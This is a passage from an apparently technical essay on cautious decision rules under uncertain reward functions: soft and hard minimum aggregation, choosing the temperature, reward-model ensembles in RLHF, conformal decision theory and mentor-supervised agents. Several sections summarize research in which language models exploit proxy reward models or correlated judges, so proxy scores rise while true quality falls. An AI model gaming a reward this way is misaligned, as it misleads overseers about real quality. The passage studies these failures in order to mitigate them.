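The hard minimum gives the best result in this example because a little effort is good under both candidates. Near x = 0 both rewards rise by about 1 per unit, so the hard minimum rises too, and the agent continues until the true reward starts to fall. In the running example the agent does nothing because even a small dose of the parties is bad under C. In general, the hard minimum determines where the agent stops if the first step is good under every candidate, but the agent never starts if every possible first step is bad under at least one.

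The hard minimum also does well here because the true reward is the lower of the two candidates at every level of effort. If the proxy had been right, the hard minimum's effort of 1 would have earned 1, while the averaging agent's effort of 10 would have earned 10.

### When averaging is the better policy

The weighted average falls with each row down the table. Someone who fully believed the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and cared only about the expected result, would choose an effort of 10 and accept a one in ten chance of −40. A designer who prefers one of the lower rows must distrust the weights or care more about the bad case than its weight of 0.1 implies.

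Over 100 turns, Armstrong's averaging robot stays on the slightly more probable square and earns 100 or nothing, which averages 50 under his assumptions. Spending half the time on each square earns 50 or 49, which averages 49.5. With β = 1 and equal weights, the soft minimum scores the first plan at 0.69 and the second at 49.4. The soft-minimum robot therefore gives up half a point of expected reward to guarantee at least 49. Armstrong's argument for the averaging robot implies that this guarantee was not preferable in advance under either candidate.

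The case for compromise is stronger with diminishing returns. Suppose the agent divides 100 units of resources between two candidates with weights of 50.1% and 49.9%, and each candidate's reward is the square root of the amount it receives. Giving everything to the more probable candidate is worth about 5 on average, since the true candidate gets 10 or 0. An even split is worth 7.07 for certain. An agent that maximizes the weighted average finds this compromise on its own, splitting the resources 50.2 to 49.8, so a small error in the weights does little harm. With constant returns, the same agent would give everything to the more probable candidate, and a small error in the weights could reverse its choice.

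Diminishing returns don't help much when the weights are badly wrong. If the true candidate has a weight of 10%, the averaging agent allocates 1.2 of the 100 units to it, for a true reward of 1.1 out of a possible 10. With the soft minimum at β = 1, the agent allocates about 37 units to it, for a true reward of 6.

Armstrong also expects averaging to cause trouble when the true reward is harder to satisfy than its rivals. An agent that considers many candidates will then put its effort into those that are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely. Rescaling the candidates removes this bias, but every method he considers introduces small distortions of its own. He also points out that averaging is safer when some options are good under several candidates. If his robot has a third square worth 0.7 under "left" and 0.5 under "right", it goes there instead, because the average of about 0.6 is higher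 than 0.501.

He considers the worst case to be one in which the ideal reward function isn't a candidate at all.

### Rewards missing from the list

No temperature protects against a true reward that is lower than every candidate. Even the hard minimum, the most cautious score the formula can give, is only as low as the most pessimistic candidate's score.

Suppose the true reward in the effort example is x − 2x², and nobody included it among the candidates. The agent's effort is at least 1 at every β, but the true reward is positive only when effort is between 0 and 0.5. Lowering the temperature raises the true reward from −190 for an averaging agent to −1 for the hard minimum, but can't make it positive.

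Lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce the damage. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* describes someone whose goal is x + 2y, where x and y draw on the same 20 units of resources. In her experience y has always been 10, so she hasn't noticed that it matters. She starts with x = 2, which makes the goal worth 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the spare resources and brings the goal to 30. Raising it further takes resources from y, and at x = 20 the goal is worth only 20. Now suppose a designer lists the candidates x, √x and ln(1 + x). All three increase with x, though at different rates, so the soft minimum is highest at x = 20 for every β, however large.

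Omitting a reward function is safe if it is never lower than the lowest listed candidate, so a designer should include extreme candidates before moderate ones. She could also add a very pessimistic candidate to stand in for any she has forgotten. But if it is pessimistic enough to cover everything, it will score every first step below inaction, and the agent will go back to doing nothing or very little.

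*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of candidate rewards with a region of possible rewards. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so every policy is a point in space and every reward function is a direction. If two reward functions rank all policies identically, the angle between them is zero. The designer specifies a proxy and the largest angle θ that she thinks could separate it from the true reward, and every reward within θ of the proxy is a candidate.

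This picture also explains why proxy maximization often starts well. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the first steps towards the proxy also improve the true reward. Eventually the agent reaches the limits of what any policy can do and has to move along that boundary, which still improves the proxy but can lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in thousands of small simulated worlds, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy harder. That percentage depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

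Their remedy is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement becomes so small that some reward within θ of the proxy might be falling. This prevented the drop in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of world, because the agent stopped to protect against the worst candidate when the true reward would usually have kept rising. The guarantee fails if the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer thought, and the result can then, in the worst case, be as bad as maximizing the proxy without limit.

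### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers who train language models have tested several cautious rules on learned candidate reward functions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores.

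Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble. They used the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The third rule is the high-temperature approximation to the soft minimum, with λ equal to β/2. Their preferred λ of 0.5 in one set of tests corresponds to β = 1 in the units of their reward models.

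A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The ensemble consisted of five much smaller models trained on the gold model's preferences, differing only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among people.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the preferences were noisy. The mean was the only rule whose gold score eventually fell, and only with noisy preferences.

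Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it unless the researchers also slightly penalized the language model for departing from its original behavior. A single reward model needed that penalty to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered. The cautious rules also limited disagreement within the ensemble. With noisy preferences, the variance across the five reward models grew about 2.5 times during training when the researchers used the mean reward, but only about 20% when they used the variance penalty.

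Suppose one of five equally weighted models overrates an answer while the others score it correctly. The mean rises by a fifth of the error, however large the error is. The soft minimum rises by at most T ln(5/4), or about 0.22T. If four of the five make the same mistake, the limit is T ln 5, or about 1.6T, and if all five do, there is no limit.

These experiments can't show whether a cautious rule causes inaction, because the language model has to write something. The lowest-score rule picks the answer whose lowest score is highest.

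Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each one. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on the answers that optimization produced, and they disagreed more when they came from different language models. Given 16 answers, two reward models from different language models would give the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

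The researchers also had to set a common zero point for the models' scores. When a reward model learns only from comparisons, adding a constant to all its scores for a given prompt doesn't change its predictions, so the lowest score across several such models is meaningless. They added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores for each pair of answers towards zero.

The table shows how a larger reward model rated the answers that ensembles of five reward models picked. The models in each ensemble came from different starting models, and the ensemble picked from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

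| Rule | Summaries | Dialogue | Summaries, smallest reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.831 | 0.932 | −0.130 |
| Median | 0.757 | 0.892 | −0.155 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.781 | 0.876 | −0.086 |
| Lowest score | 0.735 | 0.858 | −0.086 |
| Single model | 0.585 | 0.811 | −0.244 |

Every rule beat a single model, and the mean was best except when the reward models were small. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that small models' scores vary more, so a cautious rule has more to correct. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that the mean failed with small reward models and noisy preferences. Ensembles were weaker when their members shared a starting model. With the larger reward models, using the mean of five with different starting models led to summaries that beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five with the same starting model and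 85.3% for a single model.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that no ensemble corrected. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the language model's replies were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a summary with few claims has few errors. Training for better summaries doubled their length and the amount of text copied from the original, although the people who supplied the preferences had only slightly preferred longer summaries. All five reward models turned small tendencies like this into large rewards, so the ensemble did too.

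Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble represents uncertainty well near its training data, but far from that data its members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization tends to move the language model into that region. The five reward models were in effect a list of near-identical candidates that left out the true reward.

Some later work reduced the computation ensembles need, often by making the members more alike. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used reward models that share a network but have separate output layers, and preferred the lowest score to the mean. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including ensembles in which each member adds a small set of trainable adjustments to a common model. In one comparison it cites, these ensembles resisted exploitation better than those whose members had only separate output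 layers, which is further evidence for variety among the members.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging n reward models brings the result of training closer to what the true reward would have produced, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero. They leave systematic errors, the kind Eisenstein and colleagues observed, to future work.

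Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider AI judges whose errors are correlated. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In their audit, a panel of four was as reliable as about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be only as reliable as 1.8 independent ones.

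They then compared six ways of combining five judges' scores on school mathematics problems, with each rule picking one answer from 32. The plain mean picked a correct answer on 12 of 120 test problems, the lowest score and a penalty for disagreement each did so on 13, and the best single judge did so on 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could hardly have detected a modest advantage. Still, the results give no reason to expect much from the choice of rule when the judges are so alike.

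An ensemble can also fail after an initial improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from the judgments of several models instead of from correct answers. Training was smoother with several judges than with one, but true accuracy eventually fell while the judges' reward kept rising, as had happened when the model judged its own answers.

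Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates polite answers by the same amount h, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if polite answers really were better by h. Taking the soft minimum doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the shared h raises the option's score by exactly h at every β. Changing the temperature affects only the errors on which the candidates disagree.

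Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, which has errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues found more exploitation when they evaluated with a model that hadn't seen their preference data than with one that had. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems, which have checkable answers, and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

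## Choosing the temperature

No temperature corrects an error that all the candidates share, but the designer must still choose a temperature to handle errors that only some of them make. In the running example, she could calculate that any sharpness β between 0.088 and 2.19 makes the agent throw the parties. In a real case she couldn't calculate such a range without knowing every option the agent might find and its value under every candidate. She has to use other information, such as the largest loss she would accept, a record of similar cases, trial runs, or reports from the people the agent affects.

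### A loss the designer would accept

Under a candidate with weight p, an action chosen by the soft minimum scores at most ln(1/p)/β below doing nothing. To limit this loss to 2 points for a candidate with weight 0.01, a designer can set β = ln(100)/2, or about 2.3. She needs no data or trial runs, but she has to trust the weight, know what a point is worth under that candidate, and be sure that doing nothing scores 0.

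The same β sets the allowance for every other candidate. At β = 2.3, the agent can lose at most 1 point under a candidate with a weight of 0.1, and at most 0.48 under one with a weight of a third. In the running example, C has a weight of a third and throwing the parties loses 0.5 under it, so the agent would do nothing. Raising β to protect an unlikely candidate makes the agent stricter about losses under the likely ones. The designer can calculate the β that each candidate needs and use the highest, but if the agent then does nothing, she has to accept a larger loss under at least one candidate.

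She could also derive the weights from the losses she would accept. If she would accept a loss of Lᵢ under candidate i, she can set pᵢ = exp(−βLᵢ) and choose the β at which the weights sum to 1. Accepting losses of 5 under A and B but only 1 under C gives a β of about 0.37, with weights of 16%, 16% and 69%, and the agent throws the parties. Because these weights describe which losses she minds most, not what she believes, evidence about which candidate is right no longer has an obvious place in the calculation.

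The limit applies to each decision separately. If the agent makes 100 choices and scores each one alone, the total loss under C can reach 100 times the limit. The designer can avoid this by applying the soft minimum to the totals. Making β 100 times larger would also work, but it would probably stop the agent from doing anything useful.

### Doubts that data can't settle

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whose multiplier preferences use the same formula as the soft minimum, faced this problem when they modelled investors who distrust their own model of the economy. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that such an investor should worry only about alternatives that the available data couldn't easily reject. By this standard, the temperature is too low if the opponent who reweights the candidates does best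 by choosing weights that a statistician could easily reject from the data.

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) used this idea to set the caution of a typical consumer. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, works through the procedure:

1. Fix the amount of data. The lecture uses 235 quarters, to match American data since the Second World War.
2. Pick a temperature and work out the opponent's best move, which gives a worst-case model.
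3. Imagine a statistician who sees the data and chooses between the original model and the worst-case one, according to which makes the data more probable.
4. Calculate how often she would choose wrongly, averaging over the case where the original model is true and the case where the worst-case one is. This is the detection-error probability.
5. Try other temperatures until this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10%.

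A probability near 50% means the statistician is guessing, so the fear is hard to dismiss, while a probability near 0 means she would almost always spot the worst-case model.

The designer still has to choose a number, but unlike a temperature, a detection-error probability means the same thing in every model. The QuantEcon lecture compares two models of consumption, one in which shocks last forever and one in which they fade. To get a detection-error probability of 10% in both, the temperature has to be about five times lower in the model where shocks fade. With the same detection-error probability instead of the same temperature, the two models describe how markets price risk in nearly the same way.

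The method is harder to apply to candidate reward functions. Economic shocks arrive every quarter, so data can show how often each kind occurs. Candidate reward functions are included because they all fit the data so far. If they fit equally well, no reweighting of them makes that data less probable, so the statistician can only guess between weightings, whatever the temperature. Taken literally, the method would then allow the hard minimum.

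The designer needs a record that bears on the weights themselves. Suppose she has a list of earlier occasions when readings like A, B and C came apart and people then settled which one they had meant, and each kind of reading won a third of the time. Anderson and colleagues give an upper limit on the statistician's error, which for n independent cases can be written as

error ≤ ½ (Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))ⁿ,

where the qᵢ are the opponent's weights. For the modest option at β = 1, the sum in brackets is 0.80, so ten cases bring the error down to about 5% at most. Keeping the limit at 10% means a β of about 0.80 with ten cases and about 0.24 with a hundred. (The true error is below the limit, so an exact calculation would give somewhat lower values.) The agent throws the parties at both settings.

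With 1,000 cases, the error is about 6% at most even at β = 0.088, the bottom of the useful range. The designer therefore has to choose a lower β, and the agent then chooses the mood drugs. This is consistent with the method's purpose, because more evidence for the weights gives her less reason to fear that they are wrong. But a designer who finds the drugs unacceptable even when the one in three chance of disaster is well established dislikes the risk itself. Anderson and colleagues say that their way of setting the parameter depends on reading it as distrust of a model, not as dislike of risk.

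A distortion that is hard to detect can also matter a great deal. At a detection-error probability of 3%, the worst-case model in the lecture shifts each quarter's shock by only about 0.25 standard deviations. If shocks are permanent, that shift lowers expected log consumption by about 0.29 over 60 years, equivalent to a fall of roughly 25% in consumption.

### Trying several settings

A designer who can measure the outcome she cares about can train the system at several settings and keep the best. Montero and colleagues did this for RVPO, their soft-minimum training method. They trained language models on 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own checklist of 5 to 17 criteria. Each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and another language model judged whether each answer met each criterion. RVPO then standardized and combined the judgments. The researchers trained each model for 300 steps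 and tested it on HealthBench every 50 steps.

The table shows average HealthBench scores for a model with 14 billion parameters, over five training runs for each rule.

| Rule | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Hard minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum, β rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

Scores fell late in training under every rule, but least under the soft minimum. At the end, the soft minimum led the mean by about four standard errors and the hard minimum by only about one and a half, so five runs aren't enough to tell whether the soft or the hard minimum is better. With 7 billion parameters, the soft minimum finished at 0.152, slightly behind the variance penalty and a baseline in which the judge gives each answer a single overall score (both 0.160).

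Montero and colleagues chose the rising β after a sweep with the 7-billion-parameter model, using one run per setting.

| β | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Hard minimum | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| Rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |

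The final scores jump around as β changes, whereas they would peak at one β and fall away on either side if that value were clearly right. The cause is probably noise, since in the researchers' later runs with identical settings, final scores at this size typically varied by 0.03 to 0.07, which is as large as many of the differences in the table. The chosen schedule finished at 0.204 in the sweep but averaged 0.152 over five runs. Scores usually drop like this when someone picks the best of many noisy results and repeats it.

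They also chose the schedule on the same benchmark they used to report results, with no separate set for choosing it. They then used it unchanged for the smaller and larger models, which is a somewhat fairer test. The schedule did not carry over to another subject. For science questions they chose a β rising from 1 to 2, which finished at 0.000 in the medical sweep.

A cheaper method is to set β from a short pilot run. Montero and colleagues suggest the value at which the approximate penalty, (β/2)V, is as large as the worst score, which gives

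β = 2 × (average size of the worst score) / (average variance across criteria).

In their runs this settled near 4.4 within a few steps. They treat it as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and their schedule stops at 2, where several criteria still influence the result. The rule depends on standardized scores. With the raw values of the running example, it gives about 0.07 because the extreme option's variance is so large, and at that setting the agent chooses the mood drugs.

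Their noisy-judge test is a reason not to set β too high. The hard minimum gave the unreliable criterion 2.095 times an equal share of the weight, while the soft minimum gave it 1.194 times. A harsh judge that failed a quarter of the answers it should have passed had a smaller effect, with 1.174 times an equal share under the hard minimum and 1.060 times under the soft minimum. The test covered only errors that were independent from one answer to the next.

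RVPO sets zero at the average of the 16 answers, not at inaction, so these experiments can't show when a strict agent would stop acting. Standardizing also makes how much a failure counts depend on how many other answers fail. If one answer out of 16 fails a safety criterion, it scores nearly −4. If half fail, each failure scores −1, and if all fail, they all score 0 and the criterion no longer affects the comparison. The original checklists marked some criteria as essential and others as optional, but standardizing removes those weights. Reapplying them afterwards made the soft minimum do worse in the settings tested.

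The bigger requirement is a measured outcome that can stand in for the true reward. HealthBench can do this because doctors' preferences helped validate it. A designer who doesn't know which of her candidates is right usually has no such test, and if she sweeps β against one of them, she will find the setting that suits that candidate.

### Adjusting the temperature during use

A designer can also let the agent's record set its caution. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, describe a general rule for this. The agent has a control variable λ, and higher values make it bolder. After each decision it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, then updates

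λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the average loss that the designer will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmless step raises λ by 0.005 and a step with the maximum loss lowers it by 0.095, so the agent needs 19 harmless steps to recover from one very bad one. For the soft minimum, λ could be the logarithm of the temperature, which can take any value.

The rule limits the average loss without any assumption about how the world behaves, even if an adversary chooses the events. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss after t steps is ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt), so it can stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. The theory assumes that some setting, λ_safe, is cautious enough that K steps at or below it bring the average loss down to ε or less. Once λ has been that low for K steps, it stops falling. The result is

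average loss ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

If the agent starts one unit above the safe setting and K is 5, the limit with the same ε and η is 20% after 100 steps and 6.5% after 1,000.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) uses the theory to control several agents and lists what the designer must supply: a loss she can calculate once the facts are known, the update rule, and a family of controllers indexed by λ. The hardest part is finding a safe setting of λ. When the task is to predict a set of possible outcomes, a safe choice always exists because the set can include every outcome. For actions, Lekeufack and colleagues say that finding a safe choice requires knowledge of the particular problem.

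They tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a crowd, using one scene from a set of drone videos.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Avoided collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 seconds | No |
| Adjusts caution with the rule, slowest setting | 20.0 seconds | No |
| Adjusts caution with the rule, fastest setting | 16.2 seconds | Yes |
| Avoids wherever people might go, widening the area after mistakes | 24.7 to 27.2 seconds | No |
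| Always very cautious | Never arrived | Yes |

The very cautious planner got stuck far from the crowd. The planner that widened its forbidden areas sometimes had nowhere to go, and when it stood still, pedestrians sometimes walked into it. So doing nothing isn't always a safe fallback, even for a robot on a pavement. For an agent that treats patients, stopping also causes losses, and the theory doesn't apply unless a cautious policy other than stopping is available.

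Lekeufack and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover how much the agent achieves, so an agent that stays idle satisfies it if idleness is safe. But in a simulated factory, their rule kept failed grasps at the 5% target while still moving items quickly. In simulated share trading, it kept losses within the limit, but other strategies earned more when the forecasting model was poor.

The loss is hard to measure when the reward function is uncertain, because the agent has to learn afterwards how bad each decision was under the true reward, and the designer doesn't know which candidate that is. She could use complaints as the measure. People who dislike pestering would complain about the parties, and λ would fall as it should, but people on mood drugs would not complain, so the rule would record no loss and make the agent bolder.

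### Asking instead of stopping

An agent whose worst case looks bad could hand the decision to a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent that does this. Its candidates are world-models that each predict both events and rewards, so they can disagree about what is good and about what will happen. The agent updates their weights as evidence arrives. It then takes the most probable models until their combined weight passes a set fraction, such as 95%, and looks for the policy with the best hard minimum over those models. The fraction serves the same purpose as the temperature, and a higher fraction makes the agent more pessimistic.

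The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Because this rule is separate from the scoring, no candidate can prevent the agent from asking the mentor, whereas a candidate that penalizes interruptions can do so under the plain hard minimum.

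Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor, as in an example where the mentor flips a fair coin and the reward is 1 for heads and a half for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever put a whole population on mood drugs. One model on the agent's list matches the true world-model until someone does this, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before then can distinguish the two. If the agent considers a large enough fraction of its models, this one is always among them, so the worst case for mass drugging is zero. The agent then does something else or asks.

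The probability that the agent is the first to cause a given event is at most (1 − f)/(c·w), where f is the fraction, w is the starting weight of the true model, and c is the weight of the copy relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, bringing this bound down to 1% requires an f of 0.9999999. The designer doesn't have to describe the event in advance or even recognize it as bad, but she must make sure that the list contains both the true model and the copy. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by first letting the mentor act alone for a while.

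This protection also prevents new good events, since an agent that avoids causing anything new won't be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor takes that step. Nobody can run the agent as described except with very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, so we can't use them to predict how often the agent would ask the mentor in its first year.

A lighter approach lets the agent plan for itself but makes it flag any step that differs from how people usually do such things, and wait for approval. It could rent a hall and order food for the parties without asking, but it would have to flag adding a sedative to the punch, even if every candidate reward function gave that step a high reward. The designer needs a reliable measure of what is usual, and a capable planner may still find harmful steps that look ordinary.

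Approval also relies on people recognizing danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor whose own actions would never lead to disaster may still fail to recognize a sequence of actions that would. Having the mentor choose the action avoids this problem, but takes far more of the mentor's time than reviewing flagged steps.

### Starting strict and loosening

Armstrong and Gorman have proposed starting with an agent that is too cautious and then reducing its caution while keeping as much of its good behaviour as possible. The designer begins with a high β, at which the agent is idle, and lowers β until the agent becomes useful.

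In the running example, an agent limited to one option behaves the same way across the whole useful range, so its behavior at β = 0.1 gives no sign that it will choose the mood drugs at 0.08. If the designer starts at β = 2 and halves it each time, the agent throws parties at the first five settings and switches to the mood drugs at the sixth. She should therefore stop soon after the agent becomes useful, even if lower settings look harmless.

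Test runs can also falsely reassure a designer if the agent can randomize. Under the per-policy rule, the agent starts to give the mood drugs some probability when β falls to about 0.51. That probability starts near zero and is about 2.6% at β = 0.4, so a designer who watched 20 runs would have a 59% chance of never seeing the agent choose the drugs. She would learn more by reading the probabilities in the agent's policy than by watching what it does.

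The effort example is more forgiving, because effort rises and the true reward declines gradually as β falls. A designer who could measure the true reward would see the decline early. Without that measurement, she would see only the agent working harder.

RVPO's schedule runs in the opposite direction, from loose to strict. Starting with a rule close to the mean lets many criteria shape early learning, and the model's bad answers reach nobody during training. An agent already acting in the world can do harm from the start, so a schedule that suits training may be wrong for deployment.

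Conformal Decision Theory can automate the loosening. Each harmless step raises λ by ηε. If λ starts at the safe setting, the starting term drops out of the limit on average loss. In the earlier example, this lowers the limit after 100 steps from 20% to 10%.

### Errors that can't be undone

Some of these methods require trying values of β that fail. A sweep has to include such values, so the designer must run it where failure is harmless. A designer who lowers β step by step learns where the useful range ends only by going past it, unless someone inspects each new plan before the agent carries it out.

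A deeper problem with feedback during use is that the safe setting has to bring losses down within K steps, whatever happened before. If the agent has already put everyone on mood drugs, no safe setting exists, because returning to inaction doesn't restore their lives. The theory does apply if the designer counts the harm only once, in the step when it happens. But because no loss can exceed 1, a 5% limit on average loss would then allow a catastrophe every 20 steps.

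The loss allowance doesn't depend on mistakes, and it can block even unlikely disasters if someone has scored them at their true size. But under the per-policy rule it limits only the expected loss, so it can permit a small chance of an irreversible disaster. The designer can prevent this by using the per-trajectory rule, which scores each possible course of events separately. At β = 0.4 the extreme option's own soft minimum is −7.25, so under this rule any chance of it lowers the agent's score, and the agent throws the parties every time.

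She can also combine the allowance with feedback. The update rule then adjusts the temperature λ, but never above the limit that the allowance sets for irreversible losses. As long as this limit lies above the safe setting, the guarantee on average loss still holds, because the limit can only lower λ. Feedback then handles annoyances such as pestering, while the fixed limit handles the drugs.

Detection-error probabilities use only existing data, so they don't require a mistake either. But they don't account for stakes, and a long record of ordinary cases would make the agent bolder about an extraordinary one.

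Cohen and Hutter designed their agent with unrecoverable mistakes in mind. They note that no learner can guarantee low regret in general environments, because some actions lead into traps it cannot escape. Their agent avoids being the first to enter a trap, but it depends on a mentor who also stays out of them. A practical approximation would also depend on such a mentor, and they leave open whether it would keep the agent's guarantee about traps.

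Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version of their method that calibrates λ before use, on past or simulated decisions. It assumes that a bolder setting never lowers the loss, and it picks the boldest λ whose average loss over n decisions is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. The expected loss on the next decision is then at most ε. Certifying a 5% limit takes at least 19 decisions without any loss, and a limit of one in a thousand takes 999. A simulator can supply these without harming anyone, but the bound holds only if the next real decision resembles the simulated ones. That is least likely when the agent first has the chance to do something nobody has done before.

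## Whether a bias towards the status quo follows

The loss allowance measures every loss relative to the outcome of doing nothing. That baseline is a convention, and shifting the zero point of one candidate reward function can change the agent's choice even though the function still ranks the options in the same order.

The soft minimum penalizes disagreement between candidates. If every candidate scores inaction at 0, they agree about it, so it carries no penalty, but the same would be true of any other outcome they all scored at 0. The soft minimum therefore favours outcomes near the neutral point, and whether this favours the status quo depends on where the designer sets that point.

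### Three places to put the zero

A designer could set each candidate's zero at today's state, at what would happen if the agent did nothing, or at the best outcome the agent could reach under that candidate. The first two are the same only if the world wouldn't change when the agent did nothing. Suppose a recession is coming, and if the agent does nothing, A's value falls by 5 from today's level, B's falls by 4 and C's doesn't change. The table gives each option's values under A, B and C, in that order.

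| Neutral point | Nothing | Modest | Extreme | Hard minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's state | −5, −4, 0 | −2, −2, −0.5 | 25, 16, −10 | Modest |
| Result of inaction | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, −0.5 | 30, 20, −10 | Nothing |
| Best attainable | −30, −20, 0 | −27, −18, −0.5 | 0, 0, −10 | Extreme |

All three rows describe the same situation. Under each candidate, the gap between any two options is the same throughout, but the hard minimum picks a different option in each row.

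If today's state is assigned zero reward, doing nothing leads to a loss, and the parties reduce that loss. Under the soft minimum, the agent then chooses the mood drugs when β is below about 0.12 and the parties at every higher β, so setting β too high no longer makes it idle.

The same neutral point makes the agent more passive when things are improving on their own. If A and B were going to rise by 5 and 4 without the agent's help, C would be the only candidate not gaining, and the agent would be more careful not to lower it. It would stop throwing parties once β passed about 0.39, whereas with the zero at inaction it would continue up to 2.19.

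"Today" also has to be a fixed date. If the agent resets its zero every morning, a decline of 0.1 a day never looks like a loss of more than 0.1, even after fifty days, when the total loss is 5.

### A choice of zero is a choice of weights

Suppose the designer moves candidate i's neutral point up by cᵢ, so that an option previously worth xᵢ is now worth xᵢ − cᵢ. The sum inside the soft minimum becomes

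Σ pᵢ exp(−β(xᵢ − cᵢ)) = Σ pᵢ exp(βcᵢ) exp(−βxᵢ).

Let Z = Σ pᵢ exp(βcᵢ), and let p′ᵢ = pᵢ exp(βcᵢ)/Z, so that the new weights sum to 1. The new score is then

−(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) ln Σ p′ᵢ exp(−βxᵢ).

The first term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. The second is the soft minimum with the old zeros and the new weights. Moving a candidate's neutral point up by cᵢ therefore has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its weight by exp(βcᵢ) and rescaling.

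In the recession, moving the neutral point from the result of inaction to today's state raises it by 5 for A and 4 for B. At β = 1, this multiplies their weights relative to C's by 148 and 55. The weights, which were equal, become 72.7% for A, 26.8% for B and 0.5% for C. C's loss allowance, measured from inaction, rises from 1.1 to 5.3.

Conversely, someone who thinks of today's state as neutral could describe the inaction rule as using today's state as the zero but giving A a weight of 0.7%, B 1.8% and C 97.6%. A designer who would never defend those weights has no obvious reason to defend the choice of zero that produces them, unless she thinks losses from a recession matter less because the agent didn't cause them. Some people do think that, but it is a moral view, and she should know she has adopted it.

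The choice of zero matters more as β grows. In the same example, C's weight is 24% at β = 0.1 and about 0.004% at β = 2. Under a plain average, the zeros don't affect how options rank, while under the hard minimum no finite weight can cancel a shift in a zero. A designer who uses the hard minimum to avoid arguing about weights therefore still has to justify where the zeros are set.

### Savage's regret rule

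Savage's complaint that the maximin rule is too pessimistic is partly a complaint about where each reward function's zero is set. Suppose the original example also includes a candidate D, which rewards a way of life that has already disappeared. D therefore scores doing nothing at −100, the modest option at −100.1 and the extreme one at −100.2. If the designer uses the raw numbers, D alone determines the hard minimum, even though its scores for the three options differ by at most 0.2.

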